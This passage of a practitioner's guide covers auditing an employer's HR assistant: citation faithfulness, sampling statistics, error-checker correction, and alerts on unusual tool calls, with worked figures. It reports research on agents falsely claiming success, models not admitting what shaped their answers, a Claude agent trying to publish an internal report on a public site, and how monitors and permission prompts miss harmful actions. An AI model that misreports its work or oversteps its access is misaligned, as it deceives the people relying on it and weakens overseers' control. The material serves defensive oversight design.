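Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a passage that didn't support the answer, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

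Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one of their examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

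The 55 per cent figure means little, because the control shows that the model will usually cite a passage again without any planted words. The control doesn't account for the 57 per cent figure. In Khan and Bhuyan's version of that test, however, the model moved its citation for only 9 to 15 per cent of claims on questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 per cent on questions based on other web pages. They used a different model and counted more strictly, so the two sets of results can't establish a trend. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better than the original, which suggests that accuracy and honest citation need separate tests.

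*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives 57 per cent as an upper figure for "current" systems. That figure probably comes from this one test of a 2024 model and, if so, the claim is too broad. The test also can't prove that a model answered from memory, because the model may have read the right passage and then put the wrong label on it. That possibility matters for HR policies, because last year's page and this year's often share most of their wording, and a model that matches words could easily cite the wrong one.

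Asking the assistant which sources it used is not a reliable check. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models questions with an answer suggested by the user. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four attempts when it was absent. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

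These results for leading models concern users' suggestions, not retrieved pages. They still matter to employers because staff often ask leading questions, such as "I need a year's service for carer's leave, don't I?" The assistant might agree because the employee suggested it, then cite a page as its reason. Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller models to report much more accurately what influenced their answers, but an employer that rents its model can't count on its supplier to do the same.

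*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that assessing faithfulness requires looking inside the model. An employer usually can't do that, but it can test whether answers depend on the cited page. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes removing the cited passage to see whether the answer changes. Altering the passage is often more informative, because the model may find a removed rule on another page. In a test copy of the policies, the employer could change "after nine in the evening" to "after half past ten" everywhere it appears and ask about taxis four times. If the assistant still answers "nine", it isn't using the page. Fifty such questions would take a day or two to prepare, and the employer could reuse them each time the supplier updates the model.

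### Trust without accuracy

A citation lets readers check an answer, and it may make them trust the answer more even if they never check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in the answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. They also randomly gave some people links relevant to the answer and others links taken from earlier participants' questions.

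ChatGPT wrote every answer before the software added any links, so the links couldn't make the answers more accurate. People still trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links increased trust more than random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10 per cent. Moving the mouse over a number to see a web address counted as a check, so participants may have read the sources even less often. They were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and an employee with a £900 claim may be more careful. But an employer shouldn't assume that staff will find the errors.

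Frequent citation is not a sign of accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7 per cent of responses, but answered 93.7 per cent of questions correctly. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 per cent of responses and answered 85 per cent of questions correctly. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship, but the example shows that a measure of citation coverage, such as the one COSO suggests, needs to be used with a measure of whether the cited sources support the answers.

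The employer can make checking easier by showing the relevant sentence from the policy, with its date, directly below the answer. An employee can then see without opening a link that the figure in the policy is 30 days.

### Accurate citations to outdated policies

Showing the cited sentence doesn't help if the policy is out of date. The old carer's leave page lists a year's service as a requirement, so the citation is correct and precision is 100 per cent. An employee who opens the link and reads the page will only become more confident in the wrong answer.

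Lawyers have the same problem with overruled cases. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI described the rule in *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* for it, although *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* Some of Westlaw's responses relied on overruled cases without citing them, which removes the reader's best clue that the statement is wrong. They suspect that the tool added its citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law.

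An employer could make the same mistake by having the application hide links to withdrawn pages. The model would still read those pages and repeat their rules. The employer should instead remove a page from the search index as soon as HR withdraws it, while keeping a copy in the document system for investigations and claims under the old rules.

### Choosing answers and judging them

Suppose 2,000 of the month's 20,000 answers concern high-stakes topics such as sick pay, parental leave and deductions from wages. A random sample of 300 answers would contain only about 30 of them. The employer can instead choose 150 at random from the high-stakes answers and 150 from the rest. HR already reads every answer that tells someone they aren't entitled to leave, so the sample can exclude those.

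The reviewers should read the stored answers rather than ask the questions again, because a new answer may not contain the error that reached the employee. They also need the version of each page that the assistant used and the version in force at the time. They can find both using the document identifiers in the log.

Next, the reviewers split each answer into claims, as *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) does, and compare each claim with its cited source. The paper also records whether the source is credible. For an employer, this means checking that a citation leads to an approved policy rather than one team's notes about it.

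Two careful people can disagree about whether a page "supports" a claim, so they need a written standard. One possible rule is that a page supports a claim if a colleague who had read only that page would accept the claim as true for the employee who asked. Examples make the rule easier to apply:

| Claim | Page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "You'll get the money in about a week." | "Finance pays within five working days." | Supported |
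| "You can claim for the taxi." | "Staff may claim for taxis after 9 p.m." | Unsupported, because the claim omits a condition |
| "You can't claim for parking." | Does not mention parking | Unsupported, because silence is not a refusal |
| "You need a year's service." | Last year's page says so; this year's does not | Supported, but the wrong version |

Magesh and colleagues tested their standard by having another reviewer assess a random selection of 48 responses using only the written criteria, without seeing the earlier verdicts. The reviewers agreed on 85.4 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

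Correcting for chance is especially important when errors are rare. If two reviewers each approved 96 per cent of answers at random, they would agree 92 per cent of the time. Agreement of 95 per cent would then give a kappa of only about 0.35.

Two people reading all 300 answers at four minutes each would spend a combined 40 hours a month. If the second reviewer reads only a random 60, without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts, the total falls to 24 hours. The 60 must include answers the first reviewer passed, or nobody will find the errors that person missed. When the two disagree, the HR policy manager decides and adds the case to the written standard.

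### What a sample of 300 can tell

Suppose first that the employer takes a simple random sample of 300 answers and finds 12 in which at least one material claim lacks a supporting source in the right version. The estimated rate is 4 per cent. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

```
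centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                      = 4.6%
margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)       = 2.3%
range  = centre ± margin                               = 2.3% to 6.9%
```

That is between about 460 and 1,370 unsupported answers among the month's 20,000. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when errors are rare. If the reviewers found no errors in their sample of 300, it would give a range from zero to zero, even though the other 19,700 answers had not been checked.

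As with the test payments, finding no errors does not prove there are none. If an audit of 300 answers finds that all are supported, the true rate of unsupported answers could still be about 1 per cent, or 200 a month.

The calculation changes if the employer chose 150 answers from each group. Suppose nine of the 12 errors were in high-stakes answers and three in the rest, so the error rates are 6 and 2 per cent. High-stakes answers make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all answers. The overall rate is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 per cent, or 480 answers with errors a month. An employer that did not weight the groups would report 4 per cent and overstate the number by two-thirds.

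For the high-stakes group, nine errors in 150 answers are consistent with an error rate of 3.2 to 11 per cent. Month-to-month changes within that range may be due to chance. Even with a simple random sample, the employer would need to audit about 1,100 answers before a change and 1,100 after it to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 4 to 2 per cent. Each set would take nearly four months to audit.

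### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

A second language model can check all 20,000 answers by splitting each one into claims and judging whether the cited page supports them. SourceCheckup works this way, and its preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with doctors' 88 per cent of the time.

When errors are rare, an agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a checker is useful, because a program that approved everything would score well. The employer also needs the checker's sensitivity (the share of unsupported answers it flags) and specificity (the share of supported answers it passes).

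Suppose the checker has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and it flags 8 per cent of answers. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some unsupported answers have no flag. The corrected rate is:

```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
          = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1)
          = 0.03 / 0.80
          = 3.75%
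```

For a month's answers, this means:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 638 | 112 | 750 |
| Supported | 962 | 18,288 | 19,250 |
| Total | 1,600 | 18,400 | 20,000 |

Most of the flagged answers are fine. An employer that treated every flag as an error would report more than twice the true error rate, and one that automatically corrected the flagged answers would damage 962 good ones.

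The corrected rate is also very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity is actually 93 per cent, the corrected rate falls from 3.75 to 1.3 per cent. Suppose reviewers estimate the specificity by running the checker on 300 answers they have found to be supported, and it wrongly flags 15. The specificity is then probably between 92 and 97 per cent, and that uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6 per cent. The human audit of 300 answers gave a narrower range, so the checker adds little to the estimate of the overall rate until the employer has tested it on many more answers.

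The checker is more useful for finding errors to correct. If the rate is 6 per cent, 120 of the 2,000 high-stakes answers are unsupported. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the checker would flag about 196 answers, including 102 of those 120. A reviewer could read all the flagged answers in 13 hours and find an error in about half of them, compared with one in 17 if she picked answers at random. She should judge each page before she sees the checker's explanation, since reviewers can rely too much on automated output.

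### Correcting the answer or the document

An unsupported answer may be the model's fault or the policy's, and the remedy depends on which:

| What the reviewers find | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The page is clear, but the model misread it. | The assistant's owner | Adds the question to the tests and adjusts the instructions or the search |
| The search returned a page that HR had withdrawn. | The assistant's owner | Removes it from the index and finds out why it was still there |
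| Two pages disagree, or one is ambiguous. | HR policy manager | Rewrites the page |
| No page covers the question. | HR policy manager | Writes one, and the assistant refers the question to HR until then |

In every case, someone in HR should also send the right answer to the employee if she could have lost money or time off. If HR corrected only the answer, the cause would remain and the next person to ask would get the same mistake.

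Tracing one error to its source often uncovers others. Suppose five of the 12 unsupported answers cite the old carer's leave page. HR can search the log for that page's identifier without searching for anyone by name. If the search finds 90 answers, HR can write to the employees who received them and invite anyone who was discouraged from applying to do so. But the log keeps ordinary conversations for only 45 days, so if the page was in the index for longer, HR will also need to tell all staff that the assistant was giving the wrong rule, and from what date.

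## Alerts on unusual tool calls

People need about 24 hours a month to audit 300 answers because they have to compare one piece of prose with another. A tool call is a short structured record, so software can examine all 50,000 of them as they happen. When a call or group of calls looks odd, the software sends an alert so that a person can review it. Alerts are a detective control and don't stop anything on their own.

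### What the log must hold

Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for monitoring an agent: to debug it afterwards, to detect anomalies in real time and to establish accountability. The log can serve all three if it has enough detail. Here is an illustrative record of one payment:

| Field | Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Coded number of the signed-in employee | To check that she could make this request |
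| Purpose | "Payment requested", with a link to her message | To compare what she asked for with what the assistant did |
| Tool | `pay_claim` | To see what kind of action it was |
| Arguments | Claim 4471 | To see exactly what the model requested |
| Data source | Travel policy, current version; no uploaded files | To see whether an outsider's text could have influenced the model |
| Policy result | Allowed: claimant, status and amount all correct | To tell a refused request from a completed one |
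| Model version | The supplier's version number and a code for the standing instructions | To see whether the assistant changed before the problem began |
| Outcome | £48 sent to her payroll account at 14.05 | To know whether there is anything to reverse |

The purpose of a call should come from the employee's message, because the model's own explanation may be convincing but wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar choice. In auto mode, a second model checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, before they run. The checker sees the user's messages and the tool calls, but Anthropic removes the assistant's other text so that it can't lead the checker to a bad decision.

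The log should take the outcome from the payment program or the HR system, not from the assistant's reply. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 test conversations in which AI agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by confirming a refund that wasn't in the database. A log that relied on the agents' replies would record all 616 as successes.

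The code for the standing instructions is a hash, a short string that changes if anyone edits the text. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for financial institutions, includes the hash along with the model version.

For most calls, alerts need three fields that the retention scheme described earlier does not keep: the policy result, the model version and the type of data source. These fields reveal little about the employee, but search terms can reveal a lot (for example, "sick pay after an operation"), so they should be stored with the conversation text and deleted when it is.

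### Four kinds of unusual call

Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes policy detection, which looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, from anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a person or computer as suspect. It quotes an early list of how an impostor might use an account differently from its owner: at odd times, unusually often, for more data than normal, or in a strange pattern.

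For an internal assistant, a call can be unusual because it breaks a fixed rule, because of its volume, because it belongs to a rare sequence, or because it departs from what the user's peers do. The invented employer could have one alert of each kind:

| Kind | Alert | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A payment request contains anything besides a claim number. | The model adds the employee's name. |
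| Volume | The tool makes more than 90 payments in a day, when the average is 60. | A sales conference ended yesterday. |
| Rare sequence | The assistant reads an uploaded file and requests a payment before the employee writes again. | She uploaded a receipt and asked for the payment in one message. |
| Peers | An office-based employee receives six payments in a month, when 99 per cent of office-based colleagues receive two or fewer. | She is standing in for someone who travels. |

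The fixed rule works from the first day because it needs no history. The payment program rejects any request with an extra field, but the attempt is still worth an alert because whatever caused it, perhaps a hidden instruction in an invoice or a faulty update, may next produce a bad request that the program accepts.

The other alerts depend on a record of what is normal. Research systems such as *TraceAegis* (2025) learn normal sequences of calls from earlier runs. TraceAegis scored well on its own benchmark, but *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that it needs labelled templates for each scenario. An assistant with four tools hardly needs such a system, because there are only 16 possible pairs of consecutive calls and the employer can count how often each occurs.

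Comparing people with their peers needs the most care because it produces alerts about individuals. An employee who takes taxis because of a disability would claim more than her colleagues every month. Finance can give her a higher individual limit without recording the reason.

Normal tool use also changes. After an update, a model that used to search once per question might search twice, making a previously rare sequence common. The employer should then collect a new record of normal calls before relying on the sequence alert again. Poor calibration can also make a monitor useless from the start. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, a common way of setting the threshold flagged about 90 per cent of the normal agents in the highest risk tier because of a mismatch in sample sizes.

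### Ten harmful calls among 50,000

Suppose that ten of the month's 50,000 tool calls are harmful and that the alerts catch 90 per cent of them. That makes nine true alerts. The number of false ones depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of the 49,990 harmless calls that set off an alert. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, the month looks like this:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Review time |
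|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 9 | 2% | 85 hours |
| 0.1% | 50 | 9 | 15% | 10 hours |
| 0.05% | 25 | 9 | 26% | 6 hours |
| 0.01% | 5 | 9 | 64% | 2 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, reviewing alerts would take more than half of one person's working month, with about 55 false alerts for each true one. At 0.05 per cent, about one alert in four would be true and the review would take less than a day.

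False alarms also outnumbered real errors for the citation checker, but harmful tool calls are much rarer than unsupported answers. Ignoring this rarity when judging an alarm is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated the effect of such rarity on a computer network with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two break-ins a day, each leaving ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be true.

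The detection rate affects the share of true alarms much less than the false-alarm rate does. If Axelsson's detector caught 70 per cent of break-ins instead of all of them, the share at the lowest false-alarm rate would fall only from 66 to 58 per cent. For the invented employer, at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, catching seven harmful calls instead of nine would lower the share from 26 to 22 per cent.

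Axelsson acknowledges that he assumed his figures instead of measuring them. The arithmetic holds for any rare event. He also believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if she had time to investigate every one.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives this some support. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one routine permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is the decline with repetition that Axelsson feared. However, these were requests for approval rather than alerts, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automated checker, which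 blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

### Fewer calls to watch and different thresholds

The easiest way to reduce false alerts is to watch fewer calls. Only 2,500 of the 50,000 calls change anything. Suppose eight of the ten harmful calls are among them. A detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 25 false alerts and seven true ones. If it watched every call, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent to produce as few false alerts. The employer can rely on permission checks and rate limits for policy searches and leave lookups, and accept that it may miss the other two harmful calls.

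The alert threshold is a choice, and *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, lets users set it. A looser threshold catches more harmful calls but also raises more false alarms. For example, a strict setting might catch six of ten harmful calls with 25 false alerts, while a loose one catches nine with 500. The loose setting would catch three more harmful calls but produce 478 more alerts in total, which would take about 80 hours to review. At £30 an hour for the reviewer's time, each extra harmful call caught would cost about £800.

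It is not worth spending £800 to find a wrong payment of £80, but it may be worth spending that much to find a call that sent the whole company's salaries to an outsider. Alert thresholds should therefore differ between tools, so that alerts trigger most easily for the actions that could do the most damage.

The employer can measure the false-alarm rate fairly easily, because a reviewer sees every false alert and can count it. Harmful calls that raised no alert are harder to count, so the employer can't work out the detection rate just from a report that the alerts found nine problems this month.

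### False-alarm rates in recent studies

Researchers have tested many detectors on agents' records since 2025, mostly on data where misbehaviour is far more common than in an office. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors on runs of which 8.1 per cent were rogue, which it describes as a realistic base rate. Its best detector, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4 per cent of the rogue runs and gave false alarms on 5.6 per cent of normal runs, so 60 per cent of its alerts were true. With ten harmful calls in 50,000, the same detector would raise about 2,800 false alerts, and only one alert in 300 would be true. A simpler detector in the same test caught 86 per cent of rogue runs but gave false alarms on 78 per cent of normal runs.

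Internal assistants probably suffer more from ordinary faults than from rogue behaviour. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, looked for such faults in a stock market analysis assistant and a research and writing assistant. They generated runs with different questions, models and instructions, some deliberately vague. They counted a run as anomalous if it left the expected path, used the same agent or tool twice, or recorded an error. They did not plant individual faults, but their set-up made faults common, and about 62 per cent of the stock assistant's runs were anomalous.

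The best detector correctly classified about 98 per cent of the stock assistant's test runs and 95 per cent of the research assistant's. The published figures imply one false alarm in about 271 normal runs for the stock assistant and six in about 49 for the research assistant. Even the better result is uncertain, since it is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 2 per cent. The rule about using a tool twice would also be a poor fit for the invented assistant, which sometimes needs two searches to answer a hard question.

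A method that learned only from normal runs did somewhat worse, with about 9 and 12 false alarms on the same tests. It is more practical for most employers because they have plenty of normal calls and few recorded failures.

Advani trained a simple text classifier to find conversations in which the agent falsely claimed success. About 7 per cent of the conversations contained such a claim. When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of conversations, it found 72 per cent of the false claims. Half of its flags were right, so it wrongly flagged roughly 5 per cent of the conversations without a false claim. Advani recommends using it only to choose which conversations people should review.

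The paper also reports that the best language-model judge found just 13 per cent of false claims at the same flagging rate. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because its figures are consistent with a smaller test set in which nearly half of the conversations were false claims. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10 per cent of that set could have found only about a fifth of the false claims. The classifier still did better on a measure that doesn't depend on the proportion of false claims. It ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a real success about 83 per cent of the time, compared with at most 64 per cent for the judges and 50 per cent for guessing. The judges tended to believe agents that sounded confident. *StepShield*'s judge may have done better because rogue actions are visible in the record, whereas a missing refund is visible only in the database.

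Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also studied failures that arose naturally. Their best single signal came from the model's internal activity, which an employer that rents its model usually can't see. Comparing a run's text with that of successful runs was barely better than guessing. They calculate that, at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, a quarter of alerts would flag real failures if 5 per cent of runs failed, but only 6 per cent of alerts would if 1 per cent of runs failed.

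Evidence from deployed systems is scarcer and mostly comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic tested its checker on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Anthropic reduced false alarms by checking tool calls twice. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of calls, and a slower check that reasons before deciding cleared most of those. But the slower check also cleared some real problems, which raised the share of real problems missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

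BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which the same checker did much worse. The testers gave Claude Code 128 variants of four IT maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old files, many of them with ambiguous instructions. The safeguards let through 81 per cent of the actions labelled dangerous and blocked 19.8 per cent of the harmless ones. They missed so many dangerous actions partly because the product's standing rules allowed 93 of the 253 actions without sending them to the checker. A language model did most of the labelling, with some human verification, and BestHub is a secondary source, so the exact figures should be read with caution.

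| Test | Caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms if it applied to 50,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults, stock assistant, Pathak and colleagues | 97% | 0.4% | 185 |
| Ordinary faults, research assistant, Pathak and colleagues | 99% | 12% | 6,100 |
| False claims of success, Advani | 72% | 5% | 2,700 |
| Rogue agents, *StepShield* | 95% | 5.6% | 2,800 |
| Real unauthorised actions, Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% | 200 |

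Most of these studies counted whole runs rather than single calls, so the last column only gives a sense of scale. None of the detectors comes near 0.05 per cent.

Very low alert rates are possible, though. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because employees can report only what they notice.

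An employer can't assume that any of these rates will apply to its own traffic. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic records and gave false alarms on 66.7 per cent of harmless data. Public data contain too little normal work to establish an employer's rate either. Of the 10,796 runs that Ghosh and colleagues released, only 400 were harmless. A detector that raised no false alarms on any of the 400 could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, or about 370 false alerts a month for the invented employer.

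It is better to run the alerts for a month without acting on them and count how many harmless calls they flag. Training a detector on local failures takes longer. Advani's classifier lost much of its accuracy when it moved from airline to shop conversations, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to recover. At ten harmful calls a month, the employer would wait at least five months for 50 examples, even if it recognised every one.

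### Who responds and what stops

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* sets out the dilemma for whoever receives the alerts. Acting on every one is expensive when most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector pointless. One way out is to match the response to the alert, so that a weak signal triggers only a small step that is easy to undo:

| Alert | Who receives it | What stops automatically | How to undo any harm |
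|---|---|---|---|
| Extra field in a payment request | IT security officer | All payments in that conversation | Nothing to undo, because the program refused the request |
| More than 90 payments in a day | Finance officer | Nothing, until the tool reaches its daily limit | Recall or reclaim the wrong payments |
| Payment straight after reading a file | Finance officer | That payment, until the employee confirms it | Cancel the payment |
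| Six payments when peers receive two | Finance officer outside the employee's team | Nothing | Reclaim payments for invalid claims |

Like a risk in the register, each alert needs a named person and a deputy.

Narayanan and Nagaraj use a two-stage response so that one unusual reading can't trigger an irreversible step. The invented employer can hold one payment after one sequence alert, and suspend the payment tool for everybody if three different employees set off that alert within an hour. Three alerts in an hour suggest a common cause, such as a faulty update or an instruction planted on a policy page. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar rule. After one refusal, the assistant looks for a safer way to do the task, but after three in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and a person takes over.

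Suspending the tool by mistake does little harm. If finance restores it after two hours, about 15 payments are late, and finance can pay anything urgent itself. Automatically suspending an employee's own access is harder to justify, because the model may well have caused the alert, and she would then be locked out for something she didn't do.

The reviewer should start with the log entry and compare the employee's message with the tool call. She then checks in the payment system whether money has left, and asks the employee a neutral question, such as "Did you ask for this payment?" She records a reason when she closes the alert. If the same harmless cause keeps appearing, somebody should change the alert.

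Closed alerts need to stay on file. Naagarajan and Streif warn that an organisation could use a monitor to find failures and quietly drop them, so they want the alerts to be part of the audit trail. In practice, the person who closes an alert shouldn't be able to delete it.

### When an alert comes too late

A tool call takes about a second, but a person may need half an hour to notice an alert and understand it. This delay hardly matters for a leave request. But if the assistant sent outsiders ten emails containing salary data, an alert that catches 90 per cent of such emails would flag nine of them, all after they had been sent.

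In an example from inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the action before it ran. An alert a minute later might have come after a stranger had copied the report. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor checks runs after the event, although faster checks could eventually come before the action.

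Irreversible actions therefore need a blocking rule or a person's approval first, with alerts as a backup. Sometimes the employer can instead make the action reversible for a while. If the payment program holds each payment for two hours before sending it to the bank, a finance officer has time to read the alert and cancel the payment. Employees would get their money two hours later, but few would mind.

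### A harmful call that looks ordinary

Suppose an employee asks for Friday the 14th off, and the assistant prepares a request for Friday the 21st. She approves it without reading the date. The log shows one leave request, for one day, by the right person, at an ordinary time. The request breaks no rule, follows the most common sequence of tool calls and matches what her colleagues do.

A looser threshold won't help, because this call is so typical that any setting loose enough to catch it would flag nearly all of the month's 1,000 leave requests. A second detector may not help either. In the test of the stock assistant, Pathak and colleagues' best detector missed 13 anomalies, and the method that learned only from normal runs missed the same 13. Missed runs tended to be short and had values close to those of normal runs.

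Only the employee knows which Friday she wanted, so she needs another chance to notice a wrong date. The HR system can email her the date the next morning and again a week before, while she can still change it.

The assistant might also make no call and still tell her that it has booked the leave. An alert on unusual calls can't catch this, because there is no call to flag. Such omissions were common in Naagarajan and Streif's tests. They could identify an action that had put the customer's goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures, and in most of the rest the agent had stopped too early.

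The application can deal with false claims of success by writing the confirmation itself. It shows a box with "Leave booked" and a reference number only if the HR system has returned that number, whatever the model writes. Advani's results are weak evidence that independent confirmation helps. False claims of success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tests but only 3 per cent in the telecoms test, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telecoms figure comes from a single test with 15 false claims, so something else about telecoms may explain the difference.

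### A month-end surge that looks harmless

The payment tool averages 60 payments a day, but claims bunch before the monthly deadline. If it makes about 150 on each of the last two working days and 50 on the others, the volume alert, set at 90, would go off twice every month when nothing is wrong. Finance would soon ignore it, or suspend the tool on the days when the most people are waiting for their money.

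A separate month-end threshold of, say, 200 payments, with the tool's daily spending limit raised from £8,000 to £16,000 to match, would stop the false alerts but could also hide real errors. Suppose a fault in the expenses system marks 45 old claims as "approved" again, and the tool pays them a second time. On an ordinary day this would bring the total to 95 payments and trigger the alert. On the last day of the month it would bring the total to 195, worth about £15,600, which is below both limits. The officer would get no alert, and the high total wouldn't look suspicious to her because she expects a busy day.

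Better statistics would help only a little, because a month-end count of 150 payments can easily vary by 20 or more from one month to the next, and a new assistant has only a few month-ends to compare. The employer should instead set an alert for any claim number that appears twice among completed payments, since that should never happen, however busy the day is. This alert would find all 45 with hardly any false alarms, and the software can group them into a single case so that the officer reads one alert. Once finance has recovered the money, the payment program should apply the same rule and block the second payment.

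## Testing the controls and keeping the register current

The alert for repeated claim numbers would find all 45 double payments, but only if somebody has switched it on and a finance officer reads it. An employer that lists this alert in its register still has to check whether it is a good control and whether it has been working.

Auditors assess separately whether a control is well designed and whether it operates effectively. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing the financial controls of US listed companies, a control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the errors that matter when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it runs that way in practice. The standard is about accounts, but the same distinction applies to leave balances.

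A control can pass a test of its design and fail a test of its operation, or the reverse. If finance compared payments with claims every month without fail, the control would operate perfectly but be poorly designed, because most payments can't be recalled after a month. A daily comparison that finance stopped in August is well designed but did not operate for the whole year.

### Evidence for two payment controls

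PAY-01, the risk of paying the wrong employee, has a preventive control (the payment program's check on whose claim it is) and a detective one (finance's daily comparison). An auditor could ask for this evidence:

| | Payment program's check | Daily comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The written rule; one real claim followed from filing to the bank; test requests for a colleague's claim and an unapproved one | The written procedure; proof that the list of payments comes from the bank, not from the assistant; the name of someone who can recall a payment |
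| Operation over the year | Every version of the rule that was in force, with its approval; a match of all 18,000 payments against claims and payroll accounts | A saved comparison for each working day, with the time and a name; the outcome of every mismatch; the auditor's own comparison for some of the days |

The PCAOB ranks tests by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching them work, reading the documents and redoing the control. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works.

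The payment program applies its rule the same way to every request, so a few tests are good evidence until someone changes the code. The PCAOB expects an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one if the general controls over IT are effective. The auditor then mainly has to check the record of changes. This reasoning doesn't apply to a limit in the assistant's instructions, because the model may ignore it.

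A person has to do the daily comparison on about 250 working days a year. If she missed ten of them, a random sample of 25 days would include none of those ten about a third of the time. It is better to have software check that all 250 files exist and when each was saved, and to use a sample only for redoing the comparisons. If she saved ten files on the same Friday afternoon, all the files would exist, but most of those comparisons would have come too late to recall a payment.

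If the officer finds no mismatches for a year, there may have been no wrong payments, or she may have stopped looking carefully. Her manager can find out which by adding an invented payment to the list a few times a year. The dates should change each year so that the officer can't predict them, and the PCAOB also recommends varying tests for this reason.

### When a control fails

If the comparison stopped for three weeks while the finance officer was on holiday, roughly £72,000 would leave the bank unchecked, because the tool pays out about £4,800 each working day without review. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, but it judges a weakness by what could have gone wrong, so the lapse would matter even if no payment went astray.

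Finance's monthly budget review doesn't make up for the gap. Under the PCAOB standard, a compensating control has to be precise enough to catch the error in question, and nobody reviewing a budget would notice one misdirected payment of £80.

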